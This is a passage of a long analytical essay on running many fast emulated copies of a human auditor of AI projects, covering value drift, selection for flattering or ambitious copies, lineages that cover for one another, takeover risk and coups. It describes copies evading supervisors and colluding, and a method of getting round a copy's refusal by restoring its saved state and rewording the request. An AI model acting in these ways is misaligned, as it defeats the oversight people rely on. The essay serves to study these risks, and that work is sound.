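Psychologists usually measure stability by testing the same people twice and correlating the scores. A correlation of 1 means that everyone kept their place in the ranking. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) pooled 152 studies. For tests 6.7 years apart, the correlation rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. A newer meta-analysis, *Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn and colleagues, 2022), covered 178,503 people and found that stability stops rising in young adulthood. Either way, a 55-year-old auditor is probably about as settled as people get. But the newer analysis also found that maladaptive traits are less stable than adaptive ones,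 so a screening for dark traits done before the copying may not stay accurate for long.

Very long studies are rare. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,795 Americans' answers about their personalities with their answers fifty years earlier, and found an average correlation of 0.31 after correcting for measurement error. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) found no significant stability among 174 Scots whose teachers had rated them 63 years earlier. Damian and colleagues point out that the Scottish study used a single question for each trait and compared teachers' ratings with ratings by other people, which could hide stability. Both studies also began in adolescence, when people change faster than at 55.

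A copy's values matter most for trusting it, and the evidence on those is thinner. Many researchers use Shalom Schwartz's list of about ten broad values, which include benevolence, security and power. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years. The average correlation was 0.53 between the first two surveys, a year apart, and 0.44 between the first and the last. So most of the mismatch was there after one year, and much of it probably comes from people answering the same question a little differently each time. Over the next eleven years the correlation fell by only about a sixth. Power had the lowest correlation over the 12 years, at 0.38, but it also started lowest and fell by about the same proportion as the others, so the study shows no sign that people's attitude to power drifts especially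 fast.

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels, one lasting 18 years and the other 26. As people got older, they cared more about others and about order, and less about success and power. In the shorter panel, of peace activists, over 40% of the variation in answers came from individuals changing over time. Steady trends explained only about 5%, so most of the change was ups and downs. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* identifies only two earlier studies with a true lifespan approach, this German one and the Dutch one.

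The government may be able to choose an auditor whose values are likely to stay stable. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) found in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* that the values Australians considered most important were also the most stable over two years. An auditor who ranks honesty as their most important value may therefore hold on to it longer than one who ranks it fifth.

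Correlations can miss a change that affects everybody. If every member of a group becomes more ruthless by the same amount, their ranking stays the same and the correlation is 1. This kind of shift is a particular danger with copies because they all start from one mind and face the same strange conditions. The changes that humans share as they age are mostly welcome, since people tend to become more agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable. But they also tend to become more socially dominant, and dominance is the trait that experiments link to cheating. Some of the welcome changes may also depend on work, marriage and other experiences that a copy won't have.

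### Two ways to extend the curve

To estimate what a century would do, we have to extend these findings well beyond the data. Suppose that values correlate 0.9 from one decade to the next, an invented but plausible figure. If change compounds, the correlation after *t* years is

$$r(t)=0.9^{t/10}$$

That gives 0.35 after 100 years and practically zero after 1,000. But perhaps some of a person's character never changes. If that part accounts for 0.8 of the correlation and the rest halves every decade, then

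$$r(t)=0.8+0.2\times0.5^{t/10}$$

This also gives 0.9 after ten years but never falls below 0.8. The table includes a third possibility, in which the supposedly permanent part shrinks by 1% a decade.

| Subjective years | Change compounds | Stability levels off | Levels off, but with slow drift |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
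| 100 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.00003 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

The difference matters a lot to the government. Suppose honesty follows a bell curve and the auditor is more honest than about 98% of people. If change compounds and each copy drifts separately, about 230 of the 1,000 copies would be less honest than the average person after 100 years. If stability levels off, only about 4 would be.

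Fraley and Roberts (2005), in *Patterns of Continuity*, drew two curves through the same personality data from adults, one falling towards zero and the other levelling off at a correlation of about 0.55. Both fitted, so it is hard to tell which model is right. They favour the second because, although chance events change people, people also choose surroundings that suit them, and some influences, such as genes, stay the same throughout life. In data on neuroticism from childhood to age 30, correlations with the earliest scores fell quickly and then settled at around 0.2 to 0.3.

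*Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being* (Anusic and Schimmack, 2016) also supports levelling off, attributing 83% of the reliable variation in personality traits to stable influences. But *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019) objects that if correlations levelled off as quickly as that model implies, they should be the same over twenty years as over ten, and they don't seem to be.

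If change does compound, small differences in the yearly correlation become large over time. *Personality over time* (2021) estimates a correlation of 0.96 from one year to the next from some early studies, while *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* estimates more than 0.99 from other data. Over a century, the correlation between start and end would fall to 0.02 at 0.96 a year, and to 0.37 at 0.99.

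The fifty-year study doesn't settle the matter either. Damian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.23 before correcting for error, close to the 0.20 at which Fraley and Roberts had predicted that correlations starting in adolescence would level off. But a steady loss of 2.3% a year would produce the corrected figure of 0.31 just as well. Several good measurements of the same adults over fifty years could probably rule out one of the first two columns in the table. It would be much harder to distinguish the second column from the third, because they differ little within a human lifetime, though greatly after 1,000 years.

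Even if human character levels off, a copy's might not. Some of the influences that keep a person's character stable are outside the brain, such as a spouse, a home town and colleagues who expect the auditor to behave as usual. A copy would lose most of these on the first day. It would keep the brain that the auditor's genes helped to build, but the genes would continue to affect it only if the builders simulated that too.

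The government could collect better evidence than any psychologist has. A copy running at 1,000 times human speed, if that were possible, would live 1,000 years in one calendar year, and testers could question it after every decade it experienced. But they would have to keep it away from real power, so they would learn only how the auditor changes without it.

### Imitating one person for a thousand years

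It is also unclear what a faithful imitation would do after so long. Cole Wyeth had proposed using imitation learning to build safe AI advisers. On a forum, Steven Byrnes asked him why developers who could imitate a person well enough to capture how that person learns shouldn't just run a million copies at 100 times human speed and have them work on AI safety. Wyeth replied that it may be hard to imitate a human faithfully for 1,000 years. No human has lived that long, so it isn't clear what the copy should do.

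Byrnes doubts that imitation learning could get nearly that far. He thinks it can capture a snapshot of a person, but not the way a person works out new things over weeks and months. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Suppose developers stop its training at grandmaster level and train a second network on the full record of its progress. Byrnes is confident that the second network couldn't continue that progress to superhuman chess just by extrapolating, without updating its weights. Wyeth thought a future imitator could, if it were able to play about as many games as AlphaZero.

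Developers could instead add a separate learning system to the imitation, but Byrnes warns that this would undermine the safety argument for imitation. For example, a Pac-Man player trained to copy people who are kind to the ghosts will soon stop being kind if it then learns from its score. Wyeth, by contrast, meant a system trained only to imitate people, including the way they learn. Such a system would avoid this problem, but nobody has built one that works over years.

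For the auditor's copies, the difficulty starts long before 1,000 years, because there will never be a 155-year-old auditor to compare them with. If a copy becomes harsh in its seventieth subjective year, the auditor might have become harsh too, or the imitation might have gone wrong, and nobody could test which had happened. Small errors can also compound over time. If an imitation's match with the auditor's own development fell by 0.1% a year, it would be about 90% after a century and 37% after a thousand years.

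### Would the auditor see it coming?

The government might ask the auditor how much they expect to change. In *The end of history illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. At every age, people thought they had changed a lot in the past decade but would change relatively little in the next.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of their past selves. People may have overestimated how much they had changed rather than underestimated how much they would change. Researchers later compared predictions of life satisfaction from a long-running American survey with people's later ratings, and found that most people had been accurate or had expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) responded to this challenge, and Busseri and Harris (2020) replied to them.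 Life satisfaction depends heavily on events, so people might predict it well and still be wrong about their future values.

Culture seems to matter too. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected their basic values to change less than they remembered them changing, while Chinese participants expected about as much change as they remembered.

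The best recent evidence is a study of people in general, *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026). In it, 887 Americans rated personality as changing less between the ages of 15 and 90 than almost anything else they were asked about. But in surveys that followed 166,971 people, personality changed about as much as income, health and life satisfaction, and often more. So an auditor who sincerely promises to be the same person in a hundred years is probably overconfident, and a copy's assurance that it hasn't changed is weak evidence too.

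### A century of the same company

Researchers have linked solitary confinement to anxiety, depression and self-harm, but prisons often isolate people who were already unwell. A year-long study in Colorado found that prisoners in solitary did not deteriorate more than comparable prisoners, which surprised many experts. Critics doubted that the study's questionnaires could detect the harm. Albert Woodfox spent more than forty years in solitary in Louisiana and came out with his political principles apparently intact. But he could talk to men in nearby cells, and he taught one of them to read. His is also a single, exceptional case, and we hear less from prisoners who fared worse.

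The copies could talk to each other at full speed, so they would not be alone. Antarctic winter crews are probably a closer comparison than prisoners. Crew members often sleep badly and quarrel, but most recover. However, they are carefully chosen volunteers who know they will go home in a few months.

Agreement may endanger the copies more than loneliness. Groups of like-minded people tend to become more extreme after talking to each other, and 1,000 copies of one person would be more like-minded than any group has ever been. If the auditor slightly distrusts private laboratories, each copy will spend years hearing that distrust from 999 intelligent colleagues between conversations with anyone else.

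### Wei Dai's human safety problems

So far we have treated change as something that takes time, but in 2018 Wei Dai raised the possibility that a person's values might be fine in familiar situations and fail immediately in strange ones.

The idea comes from machine learning. An image classifier can be very accurate on pictures like those it trained on and mislabel others absurdly, especially pictures designed to fool it. Dai sees no reason why human values should be different. People who suddenly get great power, or face choices nobody has faced before, might find that their values no longer apply or give essentially random answers. Dai suspects that humans behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define range of situations, and badly in many situations outside it. On this view, looking for an unusually good person wouldn't help, because almost anybody might become dangerous with enough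 power and a strange enough situation.

Some of the danger comes from other people. A company that wants to influence the copies can easily check whether an argument worked by seeing whether they lift the halt. It is harder for the copies to recognize manipulation, because it can look just like useful information. A copy might also mislead itself, since someone who spends decades searching for the best argument may end up with the one that best exploits their own weaknesses.

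Shah thought the comparison with image classifiers was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly and notice when they don't understand a situation well enough. Shah expected quick moral intuitions to be horribly wrong in unfamiliar environments, but explicit reasoning has worked well in places very unlike those where humans evolved. Classifiers can fail even on pictures very close to the ones they trained on. Dai replied that reasoning might reach the right answer given enough time and friendly people to argue with, but is often wrong before then. Cults and Nazism show that people can exploit its weaknesses. On balance, Shah agreed that people would probably find some wrong arguments extremely persuasive.

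Shah hoped to reduce the problem by training the humans who supervise AI, for instance to be more cautious and morally humble. Dai asked how anyone could train a person to resist deliberate manipulation. The government could give the auditor such training before copying them, but should expect only modest benefits.

Paul Christiano agreed that people behave badly in some situations and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. But he questioned what the comparison with machine learning added, since the remedies would be quite different. He suggested studying which pressures corrupt people's values and changing institutions to reduce those pressures. He described his disagreement with Dai as mild and mostly about priorities, and preferred to keep working on getting AI to do what its users intend.

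None of them had evidence about a person living at 100 times human speed. Dai's claim about a small range may be too pessimistic, since people have moved from villages to cities and from farms to offices without their values becoming random. But those changes took generations and people made them together, and the auditor's copies would have neither advantage.

### Instinct or reflection

A commenter on Dai's posts thought reflection was the dangerous part. If your grand theory of society implies that you should kill a whole class of people, your gut feeling that this is monstrous may stop you.

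Dai answered with a puzzle in which you discover that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Is it acceptable to shut the game down? Does it matter if you save it first but never intend to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in another copy? Our gut feelings didn't evolve to handle cases like this, and leaving the game running could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere. The auditor's copies might have to answer the same questions about AI projects and about themselves.

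Dai later suggested that instinct and reflection should check each other, which seems the most sensible view. But a long, fast run would upset that balance. The copy would have a century to build theories, but it would encounter the people its decisions affect mostly in documents, so its instincts would have little to respond to. Instincts can also weaken with repetition. The first halt might trouble an auditor for weeks, but a copy that makes ten important decisions a year will have made 1,000 after a century.

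### Growth or corruption

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have suggested that once humanity is reasonably safe from extinction, it should spend a long time working out what it values before doing anything irreversible. They call this the long reflection. Fast copies look like a quick way to carry it out, since each could do a century of thinking in a year.

Whether that would help depends on where reflection leads. In a 2021 essay on the limits of idealized values, Joe Carlsmith examines the popular view that you should value whatever you would value if you knew all the facts and had thought about them clearly for long enough. He argues that there are many ways to carry out this reflection. You could hear the arguments in a different order, talk to different people or improve your mind in different ways, and you might end up with different values. There may be no fact about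 which result is right. If one of these future selves horrifies you, you have only your current values to judge whether it has learned something or gone wrong.

Christiano had earlier defended idealization against a simpler worry, that people thinking in a safe place would lack important experiences. He pointed out that they could choose any experience they thought would improve their judgement. But the auditor could be wrong about which experiences improve judgement and which distort it, and two copies that chose different experiences might each think the other had gone wrong.

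The government could at least test how much the order of the arguments affects a copy's conclusions. It could give 100 copies the same arguments in different orders and let them think separately for 20 subjective years, which would take 73 days. If 95 of them reached the same conclusion, it would probably follow from the auditor's values, though it could also come from a shared blind spot. If they split 50 to 50 according to the order they were given, that would show that the order had determined their conclusions.

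Value drift includes both growth and corruption. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the earlier self would approve. The government can do this with copies by starting a fresh one from the saved state and explaining what the older copy now believes and why. People should give that explanation, because the older copy knows which arguments would persuade the fresh one. The fresh copy's disapproval wouldn't prove corruption, since a slaveholder who became an abolitionist might have appalled his younger self.

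Looking at how the change came about may help more. Suppose that after 60 subjective years a copy decides that companies should no longer be able to appeal against its halts. If it can list forty appeals that delayed urgent repairs, people can check them. If it has merely grown tired of companies' objections, the government should suspect corruption, particularly since the new opinion would give the copy more power.

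### Choosing a speed

The government could avoid having to choose between the drift models by running 10,000 copies at 10 times human speed for a year. Both models give a correlation of 0.9 after ten subjective years and disagree seriously only later. The government would still get 100,000 person-years of work for roughly the same total computing. Each copy would be 65 at the end, when many human auditors are still working, and would see the minister every ten subjective weeks instead of every two years. Restarting the copies from a saved state every ten years would also limit drift, but it wouldn't speed up the minister's replies.

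A copy doesn't need to run at the same speed all day. Reading ten years of accounts at 100 times human speed does little harm if the copy then slows down to discuss them. It should run slowly enough for people to interrupt when it talks to the company or decides whether to halt the project.

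## Which personalities multiply when minds can be copied

The government has so far decided whose mind to copy and how many copies to run. Once a copy costs no more than the hardware it runs on, other people will make copies too, mostly of the minds that earn them the most money. A mind that could seize hardware could multiply without anyone paying to run it. Either way, after a few years the copies may be very different from the ones chosen at the start.

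### How a small advantage grows

This can happen among copies of one person. The 1,000 copies all begin as the same auditor, but after a few subjective years they differ slightly. Suppose the ministry reviews them every day, ends a few that it finds less useful and replaces them with duplicates of others. Ten of the copies habitually tell ministers what they want to hear. Ministers like these ten a little better, so their number grows 2% faster per review than the rest.

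If a type of copy starts with a share *x*₀ and outgrows the rest by a fraction *g* in each cycle, its share *x* after *n* cycles satisfies

$$\frac{x}{1-x}=\frac{x_0}{1-x_0}\,(1+g)^n$$

The flatterers make up half of the copies when the right-hand side reaches 1, so

$$n=\frac{\ln 99}{\ln 1.02}\approx 232$$

That is less than eight months of daily reviews. By the end of the year, 93% of the copies are flatterers, although no minister asked for any. The table gives the times for other advantages.

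| Growth advantage per cycle | Cycles to go from 1% to half | If a cycle is a day | If a cycle is a 25-year human generation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 4,597 | 12.6 years | 115,000 years |
| 0.5% | 921 | 2.5 years | 23,000 years |
| 2% | 232 | 7.6 months | 5,800 years |
| 10% | 48 | 7 weeks | 1,200 years |

Starting out rare does little to keep a personality type from becoming common. With a 2% advantage per cycle, a type that begins as one copy in a million takes 698 cycles to reach half the population, only about three times as many as a type that begins at 1%.

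The calculation assumes that the advantage never changes. A minister surrounded by flatterers might come to value the few remaining critics, and the process would stall. But a ministry that judged copies only by how many cases they closed would have no similar reason to change which copies it favored.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced this kind of selection with language models. They gave arithmetic problems to 20 agents that used the same model and differed only in their written instructions. Each agent earned 100 units of currency per answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a copy of one of the five most profitable agents, with slightly reworded instructions.

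After 25 rounds, the agents' average output had fallen from 309 tokens to 160 and their accuracy from 37% to 10%, although the researchers had not rewarded wrong answers. Agents that wrote out their working got more answers right but went bankrupt more often. On average, 93% of the final agents descended from a single founder. When the researchers fined wrong answers and made tokens free, accuracy rose to 94%. Accuracy did not fall when they replaced agents at random, so the rewording can't explain the drop.

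Nobody told the agents the rules or how they were doing, so they can't have planned any of this. The experiment used one model and one very simple task, but a ministry that kept renewing whichever copies produced the cheapest reports could easily lose the auditor's thoroughness in the same way, even if every copy stayed honest.

### Hanson's economy of copies

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) applied similar reasoning to a whole economy. His example is an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more of her. A lender offers to finance the hardware for a copy, which will repay the loan from its wages. If she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, she agrees. She keeps agreeing to more copies until wages fall so low that she would rather not have another copy living on them.

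Hanson later explained to Gizmodo what would set the wage for each type of job. In symbols, it is

$$w=h+\frac{T}{n}+m$$

where *h* is the cost of running a copy, *T* is the cost of training for the job, *n* is the number of trained copies who share that cost, and *m* is whatever extra it takes to get two productive lineages to compete. Suppose that running a copy costs $10,000 a year and training costs $1 million a year. One lawyer's copies will work for $2,000 above their costs and another's for $5,000 (all invented). With 1,000 trained copies, the wage is 10,000 + 1,000 + 5,000 = $16,000. With a million, it is $15,001. If the first lineage asks slightly less than that, it takes the whole trade. A human lawyer who needs $30,000 to live on has dropped out long before.

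A large fraction of contract lawyers would then be copies of one person, and the same would happen in other jobs. Hanson expected the most common values to become those of the few originals most willing to work for very little. Lenders would speed this up by looking for such people, who would be the most likely to repay. People who copied themselves only because they liked having copies would do well at first but later lose out to the lineages that invested their money best.

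In 1994, Hanson thought copies of the first few dozen originals might fill almost all jobs. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive lineages, whose originals would be about one in eight million people alive today. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that he imagines billions or even trillions of copies in each lineage. Wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. The typical copy would be smart, conscientious, agreeable and religious, and might work 12 hours of every subjective day.

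In passages Econlib quotes from the book, the fall in wages depends on enough copies being willing to copy themselves and on copies not having organised to avoid competing with each other. Hanson also assumes that emulations arrive well before other software can do the same work, which looks doubtful now that language models have come first. If copied people have to compete with cheaper software, they may find work only where buyers want a particular human's judgement, as the government does. Buyers would still select among copies, but a good reputation might matter more than a low wage.

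### Lineages that accept deletion

The copies Hanson describes mostly act in their own interest. Shulman argued that they would lose to "superorganisms", his term for lineages whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for a shared aim.

People work much better at some times than at others. A lineage could save a copy's state when it was most alert, start a duplicate from that state whenever a short job came in, and delete the duplicate afterwards. To use invented numbers again, suppose an ordinary copy works 12 hours a day and produces one unit of work an hour, while a copy at its best produces two. In 24 hours on the same hardware, the ordinary copy produces 12 units, and a series of fresh duplicates working around the clock produces 48. Self-concerned copies would try to escape this arrangement.

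Shulman thought that training might matter even more. A lineage could teach thousands of copies in different ways, build the next generation from whichever did best and delete the rest. Its lead would grow with each round. If wages had already fallen close to the cost of hardware, less productive lineages could no longer pay for the hardware they ran on. A lineage that grew twice as fast as its rivals would go from 1% of copies to more than half in seven cycles.

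He also pointed out that suitable people may already exist. In a survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that you would survive if a machine destroyed your body and built an identical one elsewhere. Someone who holds this view may see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Even an original who cared only about their own future copies would want those copies to care equally about one another.

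His most alarming example is a war between two countries, each of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace its lost members as it built new hardware, so it might see the loss as little different from its daily deletions. If its numbers doubled every month, the rate of economic growth Hanson assumes in his book, it would recover in just over three months. A country of superorganisms might therefore start a war that no human country would risk.

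Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain. Species and human organisations have had strong reasons to achieve them, but loyalty within a family or a firm is still much stronger than loyalty within a nation. Copies who do different jobs learn different things, and it may be hard to merge what they learn into one mind. A lineage that kept restarting every copy from a single state would therefore innovate less. The copy that was best on average might also be much worse at each job than a specialist.

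Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains more cheaply. A person could agree, before being copied, that the copy would stop running when it could no longer pay for its hardware. This would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, whether or not they were devoted to their lineage. They would still need property rights to protect them from other lineages. He concluded that Shulman had shown at most that organisations of copies would be somewhat larger than ours, not that one would run the world.

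*The Age of Em* also expects short-lived copies to do most of the work, and estimates that they would cut costs by a factor of two or three. Both writers therefore expect the most common copies to be ones who don't mind ending, but they disagree about why those copies wouldn't mind. The reason would matter a great deal if the copy were an inspector, because one that stops for the sake of its lineage has a reason to cover up another copy's bribe-taking, while one that stops because it agreed to a contract may still report it.

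### What competition could remove

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two scenarios for what the winners of such a competition would give up. In the first, they give up art, jokes, games and friendship, which take time. Our ancestors may have needed some of these to attract partners and show off their abilities, but copies can reproduce without partners and could pay someone to certify their abilities. If constant dull work pays best, lineages that do nothing else will take over, even if they begin as a small minority. In the second scenario, copies buy more and more of their thinking from specialised modules, until the world is very rich but has no conscious beings to enjoy it.

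Bostrom predicted neither outcome. He argued only that competition having produced us is no reason to rely on it to lead somewhere good. *The Age of Em* is more cheerful, and describes poor, busy copies who enjoy luxurious virtual surroundings and mostly think their lives are good. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) argues that human values themselves came from harsh competition. That is a fair reply to the claim that competition can produce only monsters. But our ancestors had to raise children and live among neighbours they couldn't replace, and copies might not have to do either.

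Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on Can goodness compete*, revisited the question, looking for ways good values might themselves be a disadvantage. The worst competitors in this debate are "locusts", which care only about growing and consuming. One respondent guessed that there is about an 80% chance that defending territory in space will be easier than attacking it, so locusts would destroy only about 20% of the future's value on average. The guess is very rough, but it shows how much the outcome depends on whether slower-growing groups can keep what they have.

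The government could lose a trait it needs in its auditor long before anyone reaches space. Suppose one copy of the auditor spends a third of its time in a simulated garden, while another works whenever it is running. Each hour of the first copy's work then costs 50% more. A ministry short of money would renew the second copy, even though contentment with a garden might have helped keep the auditor from wanting more power.

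### Docile copies and ambitious ones

Another economist, Bryan Caplan (2016), thought that selection would make copies safe. People would control the first copies, choose humble workaholics who would serve their employers without complaint, and then breed copies for docility, as farmers have bred cattle. One such person would be enough, because copies of a single enslaved worker could fill every post in which slavery was allowed, as Hanson points out in *The Future of Slavery*.

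Caplan found Hanson's own picture much more frightening. In a world where copies live through thousands of years in one calendar year, a 0.5% chance per generation that they take everything from humans adds up to around 40% a year. That implies about 100 generations:

$$1-0.995^{100}\approx 39\%$$

At 100 times human speed, one year would contain only four 25-year generations, and the same assumption gives about 2%, though the 0.5% figure is itself invented. When Caplan later wrote that Hanson saw a 30% chance of copies exterminating humanity within a year of their creation, Hanson replied that he had meant at most 30%.

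Caplan also argued that the whole forecast depends on whom people decide to copy, and that no standard theory predicts whom they will choose. Hanson, in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, objected that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots, and that he had found no research suggesting that robot-like workers do best in modern jobs. In his later review of slavery, he noted that passive people tend to be more agreeable, which helps in most jobs, but also more neurotic, which doesn't.

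Hanson is probably right about auditing, since an auditor who never objects is not much use. But the people who pay for an auditor don't always want a good one. Companies benefit from a docile inspector, and so does a minister with something to hide. Whoever decides which copies continue will get more of the traits they like, whether or not those traits benefit the public.

There is a similar disagreement about AI in general. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI systems won't want to dominate us, because people select them for being useful and even submissive, whereas natural selection made humans compete for resources. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) also describes selection by users, since models that score well are used more and so have more descendants. But a copy of a person already has whatever drives human evolution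 produced. Selection for usefulness could weaken those drives over many cycles or favour copies that hide them well.

Diligence is the trait most likely to spread, and it makes a copy more thorough at whatever it does, including evading its supervisors. Ambition could spread too. *The Age of Em* expects successful copies to behave like people who get and keep power today. They would promote themselves, flatter their bosses and seldom criticise them. Few governments would knowingly appoint such an auditor, but the flatterers in the earlier example gained their positions without anyone choosing them.

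Whether a copy's loyalty is safe depends on what it is loyal to. A copy loyal to the law might report members of its own lineage who break it, but it would compete with lineages whose members protect each other. If those lineages won more posts as a result, loyalty to the lineage would spread.

The effect of breeding out the fear of deletion is harder to judge, because it makes a contented copy safer but an ambitious one more dangerous. A copy that doesn't mind being deleted has no reason to seize power just to survive. But deletion is also the main punishment a government could threaten it with. The ambitious official described earlier acted once the chance of success reached about 14%. With nothing to lose from failure, the same official would act at 5%.

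Willingness to be copied is as often a warning sign as a virtue. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group on Bostrom's work, pointed out that some people would agree to copying with almost no assurances because they are egoists who don't regard the copy as themselves and don't care what happens to it. Such people would multiply quickly in an unregulated market, and they may care just as little about anyone else.

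### Who could stop it

Within its own scheme, the government could easily stop this selection. If it always starts new copies from the same saved state, rather than from the copies ministers like best, habits such as flattery can't build up from one cycle to the next. It would lose any useful skills the copies had learned, but it pays for the copies out of taxes and doesn't need them to win a market.

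It could also try to make good behaviour advantageous. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models competing lineages of AI systems that sometimes suffer failures affecting all their members at once. After a failure, a lineage depends partly on people to restore it. If people prefer to restore members that have helped them, then helping people works as insurance, and it can spread even though it is a disadvantage in normal times.

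Suppose a failure happens in 2% of cycles and helping uses a tenth of a member's resources. If people always recognise which members helped and no lineage can restore itself, the lineages that do best in the model help 0.02/0.1, or 20%, of the time. If people judge correctly less than about 86% of the time, lineages that never help do best. Even with perfect judgement, lineages that never help also do best once a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can.

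Regular rewards work better. In this example, if people judge correctly 90% of the time, a reward worth 12.5% of a member's normal earnings is enough to favour lineages that always help. But Lo and Zhao also find that harsh penalties can favour lineages that only appear to comply, and that good behaviour established by control may erode when the control ends. The government would have to keep paying the rewards and recognise honest copies more reliably than any current test allows.

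None of this would affect lineages in other countries. Hanson argued in 1994 that a national ban would only delay copying until another country allowed it, and that people might copy themselves in secret. He preferred to tax copies and give the money to those who lost out. Minimum wages for copies might help too, but a country that set them could lose business to its neighbours. Bostrom also favoured taxes over bans, combined with subsidies for the kinds of mind we value. But he thought a country with such policies would fall behind rivals that pursued only growth, so in the long run only a single authority with no outside competitors could control the process. He called this a singleton, and thought it could take many forms, from a democratic world government to a stable alliance.

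Hanson agrees that strong global coordination could prevent the growth in copies, but thinks it would need a level of surveillance that is hard to manage. How hard depends partly on hardware. As long as an emulation needs roughly 20,000 high-end chips, inspectors could look for large data centres, but imitations based on language models are much easier to hide.

Shulman suspected that governments might need copied police officers to enforce rules about copying. The auditor's copies would be obvious candidates, since they work fast and already have the authority to halt any AI project. But every project that copies someone else is a potential competitor to theirs, and a lineage that could halt all such projects would become the only one left.

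## How many posts one person's copies may hold

If the auditor's copies do good work, ministers will want them for other jobs. The copies already know the files, and they could check one another's reports, hear companies' appeals or run the computers they all depend on. Each appointment might seem sensible on its own, but together they could leave nobody outside the lineage able to say no.

### The people a ruler needs

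Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and judges. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this dependence restrains rulers. They can't badly mistreat the part of the population their soldiers come from, because the soldiers might overthrow them or stand aside while somebody else does. Soldiers and officials can also refuse particular orders, or apply a harsh law gently. The paper compares a state run by AI with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them.

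Kulveit and colleagues mostly worry about a slow loss of human influence that nobody needs to plan, while Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups deals with deliberate seizures of power. A coup has always needed many people to cooperate, or at least to do nothing, and the report argues that a leader with enough capable and loyal AI systems could stage one without them. Somebody would normally have to build that loyalty in, but copies of the auditor would share the auditor's aims from the start.

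Ten copies of one person are less likely than ten different people to block an illegal order, because refusal depends on one person's conscience instead of ten. Suppose ten officials must each carry out part of the order, and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the ten are fresh copies of one such official and face the same question, the chance is close to 80%. Real officials watch what their colleagues do, so the figure for them would be somewhere in between.

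A copy's refusal is also easier to get round than a soldier's. A soldier who refuses an order remembers it and may tell a newspaper. Whoever controls a copy can restore the state saved before the request, so that the copy doesn't remember it, and ask again in different words. If each new wording has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts will work is about 95%.

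Some ministers would welcome having copies in place of officials. According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI appeals to governments partly because, if they can control it, it won't build its own power base or challenge authority out of personal conviction. But a minister who replaced officials with copies to avoid being challenged would have nobody to turn to if the copies stopped obeying.

### How much refusal is worth

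People who could refuse harmful orders often carry them out, as King Leopold's agents in the Congo and Hoover's at the FBI did for years. This is a serious objection to relying on human officials, but it probably understates what they contribute. Rulers avoid giving orders that they expect people to disobey, so the orders that officials deter are missing from the historical record.

Another objection is that developers can build AI that refuses to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, highlights its comparison of Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should likewise refuse to help with an illegitimate concentration of power, even if Anthropic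 asks.

If such training works, an AI official might be more reliable than a frightened clerk. But the government can't train the auditor's copies this way without making them unfaithful to the original. It can only find out what the auditor would refuse to do, and every copy will start out refusing the same things.

If the inspectors all belong to one lineage, courts, newspapers and voters may not be enough to keep them in check. Kulveit and colleagues argue that every institution will face the same pressure to replace people with AI, and that institutions can corrupt each other as easily as correct each other. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes.

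That reply is more convincing for a whole economy over several decades than for one ministry over one year. A court of human judges could still overrule 1,000 copied inspectors, as long as the government didn't appoint copies as judges too. The objection therefore supports restricting which posts the copies hold.

### Why copies are poor reviewers of each other

The government might hope that 1,000 copies would catch one another's mistakes. Whether they would depends on how often they make the same ones.

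Suppose *n* reviewers judge the same question, each reviewer's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

With independent reviewers it would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers who would do equally well:

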